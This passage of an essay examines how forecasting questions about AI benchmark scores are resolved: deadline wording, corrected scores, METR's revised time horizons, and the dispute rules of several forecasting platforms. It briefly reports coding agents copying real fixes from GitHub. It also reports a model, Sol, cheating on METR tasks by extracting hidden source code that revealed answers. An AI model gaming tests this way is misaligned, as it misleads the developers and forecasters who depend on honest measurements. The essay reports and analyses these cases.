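A developer can also publish a misleading score without meaning to. When Liu and Han first tested coding agents with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the internet. A company that left web access on could report a high score in good faith, even though its model had mostly looked up the fixes instead of working them out. That score would have to count under a best-score question that allowed any tools. A resolver could catch the problem if the company published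 records of what the model did in each attempt, but a second run with the same settings would probably reproduce the inflated score.

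## Which date counts, and whether a settled question can be reopened

A developer may have a score before a question's deadline but publish it afterward. Suppose the question is whether Heron will score at least 75% by December 31, 2027. On that day, its best published score is the student's 71%. On January 8, the start-up publishes its score of 83%. Heron has been available since March, so the answer depends on how the criteria treat the date of the result.

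### "Achieved by", "reported by" and "as of"

If the criteria require a score "achieved by December 31", the resolver has to find out when the start-up ran the test. If they require a score "reported by December 31", only the publication date matters. "As of December 31" can mean the best score that existed that day, even if nobody knew about it, or the best score a reader could have found that day.

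| What the start-up does | Achieved by | Reported by | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the test on December 20, publishes the score on December 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs the test on December 20, publishes the score on January 8 | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Publishes its harness on December 20, first runs it on Heron on January 5, publishes the score on January 8 | No | No | No |
| Publishes the score on December 28, withdraws it on January 15 because of a mistake | No | Yes | Unclear |

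None of the three wordings counts the January 5 result, even though Heron could have scored the same 83% in December. A question writer who wants to include it has to set separate dates for the model and the score, as in "a model released by December 31 scores 75% in a test published by June 30".

"Achieved by" has a practical drawback too, because the resolver may have only the start-up's word for when it ran the test.

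Polymarket traders disagreed over the same distinction in 2026, in a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. On June 1, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, Yes traders argued that the sale happened in time, and No traders argued that the public learned of it too late. Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify."

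Yes shares fell below one cent within seconds, according to Galaxy (2026), a firm that reportedly had money in the market. The market resolved No with 98.6% of the voting power. Coin Insider (2026) explains that the same sale counted as a Yes in the market with a June 30 deadline. Traders couldn't have relied on precedent either, because Polymarket had allowed information published after the deadline in an earlier dispute, which Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* describes.

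### Missed and corrected scores in the 2025 survey

AI Digest's 2025 survey had problems with dates and sources on three of its five benchmarks. One was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and measured 45%.

The mistake didn't affect the final score of 82%, but it probably affected the forecasts. The median forecast was 62%, or 27 points above the stated 35%. If respondents had added 27 points to 45% instead, they would have said 72%, and their error would have been 10 points rather than 20. If they had expected AI to close the same share of the gap to 100%, they would have said about 68%. The wrong starting point could therefore explain 30% to 50% of the error.

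The respondents' grades are still correct, because they predicted a final score and that score was 82%. But the 20-point error is weaker evidence that they underestimated the pace of progress. A respondent who knew about the government test also had an advantage that had little to do with foresight.

The 82% score doesn't quite match the question, because Binksmith and colleagues had promised to use the original 40 tasks and Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of them, as Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39. On all 40, it would have scored 80% or 82.5%, which would hardly change anyone's grade.

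The correction to OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, mattered more. Epoch AI first gave the final score as 66.3% in its review of the survey, then changed it to 72.6% after publication. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also moved the AI score from below the human score of 72.4% to just above it. A forecaster who gave AI a 25% chance of reaching 70% would have had their Brier score worsen from 0.06 to 0.56.

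Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* resolved on January 17 to the 70–80% range, using AI Digest's corrected figure. With the earlier figure, it would have resolved to 60–70%. The traders' comments suggest that a high score was easy to miss because the leaderboard's default view showed only one category of system.

*Checking in on AI-2027* reviews a published scenario about AI's near future. After posting it, the writer discovered a higher OSWorld score, from a harness that the company Simular had built around GPT-5, and had to revise the review.

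If the 72.6% was public by December 31, the first figure was an error, and correcting it was fair to everyone. The harder problem was that OSWorld's developers had changed most of the tasks in July. Lifland, the resolver, had said he would estimate a score on the original version or resolve the market as N/A, but traders later understood that scores on the updated version, OSWorld-Verified, would count.

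There was no simple way to convert scores between the two versions. In one trader's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% on the original to about 36% on the update, while OpenAI's computer-use agent fell from 36% to about 31%.

The final RE-Bench score was 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro, and covered only five of the seven tasks. Its score on all seven would have been 1.04 if it had averaged 0.8 on the other two, or 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. Epoch AI also points out that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have done better, but nobody had evaluated them.

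No one can therefore know whether the median forecast of 1.1 was as accurate as it looks. A respondent who forecast 1.3 might have been right about the best model available in December but still received a worse grade, because that model had no score.

### The 2026 clauses for revised scales

AI Digest's 2026 survey has rules for some of these problems. One question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 37 benchmarks into one number when the survey opened. Under the criteria in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the question resolves to the highest score Epoch AI reports as of December 31, 2026. If Epoch AI changes its method or benchmarks, the resolver uses its latest official scores at year-end. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, he may adjust them or resolve the question as ambiguous.

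Suppose Epoch AI adds five points to every score in November, raising the top model's score to 172. If Lifland treats this as a routine revision, the answer is 172. If he decides the scale's meaning has changed, he can convert the score back to 167, which is in a different range on Manifold.

Under another clause, Lifland may count a model released in 2026 even if it was evaluated after year-end, as long as the delay gave it no unfair advantage. For example, the harness should have been available in 2026. If Heron were a 2026 model, this would allow a January run with a harness from December but exclude one with a harness invented in January.

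The clause sensibly avoids penalizing forecasters for a slow tester, but it sets no final date for late evaluations. It also fits a model that nobody had tested by New Year better than one like Heron, which already had several scores.

Slow testing is common. METR, which developed RE-Bench, says that measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both 2025 models, were added only in February 2026, so neither model's result could have settled a question about horizons reported by the end of 2025.

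### How METR's time horizons changed

To measure a time horizon, METR runs a model on software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

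The 2026 survey's question is about how quickly this horizon doubles. Its criteria are in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* They switch to a new set of tasks if METR releases a clear successor with comparable difficulty at each length. METR released one on January 29, four days after the survey closed.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that the new version has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. METR also moved to a different harness. The estimates for old models changed, although the models had not:

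| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of the changes came from the new tasks and from chance. The new estimates were generally within the old margins of error, which for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. But a question with a five-hour threshold would have resolved No for Opus 4.5 in December and Yes at the end of January.

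METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that in March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 7% cut would have put Opus 4.5's time horizon back under five hours.

The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because older models' estimates fell and newer models' rose. It may have the opposite effect for 2026. One trader on Manifold noticed that higher figures for late 2025 make growth during 2026 look slower.

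Suppose the best model a year after Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes. Using only the start and end of the year, the doubling time is

12 / log₂(1,200 / 289) ≈ 5.8 months with the old estimate, and

12 / log₂(1,200 / 320) ≈ 6.3 months with the new one.

These fall in different ranges on Manifold. The survey actually fits a line through all the record-setting models of the previous 12 months, so one revised estimate would usually matter less.

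What counts as a success can matter far more than which tasks are in the set. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
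|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon reported by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Sol fell well short of that under METR's usual method but far exceeded it under either alternative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

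METR also thinks the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If a new prompt got Sol to solve the same tasks honestly, Sol's official horizon would rise without retraining. A resolver would then have to decide whether a score from a later prompting method counts, even though the new prompt had only stopped Sol from cheating.

### What the platforms allow

Forecasting platforms have different rules for reopening a question. On Metaculus questions about when something will happen, forecasters predict the date of the event itself, so evidence that arrives later can count. Metaculus may also correct a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time. By that standard, a resolution was wrong if it overlooked an OSWorld score that had already been published, but not if the score only came out later, in January.

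Metaculus can also resolve a question on initial results and change the resolution if the final results differ. This suits elections, where the first call is occasionally wrong, and it could suit benchmark scores that a tester is still checking. If a source becomes obsolete, the administrators try to find an equivalent, unless the question's writer has ruled this out.

Manifold gives more weight to the market's creator. Under its guidance, moderators can correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but not one that is defensible, "even if poorly". If a creator resolves a market too early but is probably right, moderators suggest reopening it but otherwise leave it alone unless later events change the answer. If a creator doesn't respond and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on an interpretation, or the market resolves N/A.

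To resolve a Polymarket question, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. Others can dispute the proposal, and disputes can go to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA. According to Polymarket, an undisputed resolution takes about two hours and a disputed one four to six days. Polymarket can add clarifications after trading begins, but they cannot change the question's fundamental intent. It can also overturn an outcome and refund users, although Polymarket Guide's *Refunds* describes this as rare.

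Kalshi, a US exchange, has the firmest rule on AI leaderboards. For its contract on the Chatbot Arena rankings, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time each day and ignores revisions made after the contract expires, so payouts follow the leaderboard at expiration even if it contains a mistake. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* contract has the same clause for coding scores on the benchmark LiveBench.

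When Kalshi can't determine an outcome, it can settle the market at the last traded price, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. If traders dispute whether a new harness counts and Yes shares last sold for 28 cents, each Yes share would pay 28 cents, so the traders' guess about Kalshi's decision would set the payout.

| Platform | Evidence after the deadline | Correction of a settled question | If no outcome fits |
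|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Can count if the event happened in time | Administrators can correct errors | Ambiguous or annulled, with no scores |
| Manifold | Creator interprets the criteria | Moderators correct clear mistakes | N/A |
| Polymarket | Did not count in the 2026 bitcoin market | Rare reversals and refunds | Can pay both sides half |
| Kalshi | Later leaderboard revisions don't count | Has paid users after an error | Can pay the last traded price |

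### Paying once and grading twice

Real-money markets have good reason to settle quickly, because traders can't use their money elsewhere while they wait. In one filing, Kalshi reports that members wanted election contracts to resolve before official certification. Winners may spend or withdraw their payouts, and then somebody else has to cover the cost of a correction.

Kalshi has corrected at least one such mistake. It wrongly settled some markets on football teams' wins and first refunded what traders had paid for their shares. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* quotes a later email promising the rightful winners the full $1 per share. An exchange can afford this for an occasional mistake, but it couldn't pay a new set of winners every time someone found a better prompt for an old model.

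A research record doesn't have this constraint, because a Brier score is very easy to change. It can keep two grades for each forecast. The grade at the deadline would use only results published by then, and the researchers would correct it only if they had missed or misread one of them. A second grade, perhaps a year later, would cover the same models but include newer methods and results.

In the Heron example with the January 8 result, someone who gave an 80% chance of reaching 75% would score 0.64 at the deadline and 0.04 a year later. The two scores show that the forecaster was wrong about what people would demonstrate by December, but right that the model could reach 75%. For MATH, the later grade would include the GPT-4 code result that came out just after Steinhardt's 2023 deadline.

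Forecasters should give a separate probability for each date. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of success by the deadline and a 70% chance by a year later. If the researchers accept only one number and average its Brier scores for the two dates, she gets the best expected score by answering 60%, which isn't her belief about either date.

The researchers also need to fix the later date in advance. Waiting longer favors people who gave high probabilities, since new methods can only turn a No into a Yes. If the researchers chose the date afterward, they could make either optimistic or cautious forecasters look better.

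Researchers can handle revised scales in much the same way. METR published both its old and new data, so researchers can grade a forecast about Opus 4.5 against both the estimate at the deadline (289 minutes) and the later one (320 minutes). ARC Prize's change to the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 was harder to handle because outsiders couldn't calculate new models' scores under the old method.

A forecast can also need correcting. The AI 2027 scenario's graph of future time horizons contained an error. Lifland (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reports that actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph, but 1.04 times as fast as on a corrected one, after an adjustment for METR's new tasks. The two figures let readers judge his published forecast separately from the model behind it.

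The later grade is only useful if someone can still run the old model. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1, partly because some were no longer public. Researchers who plan a later grade may need to arrange continued access before the developer withdraws the model.
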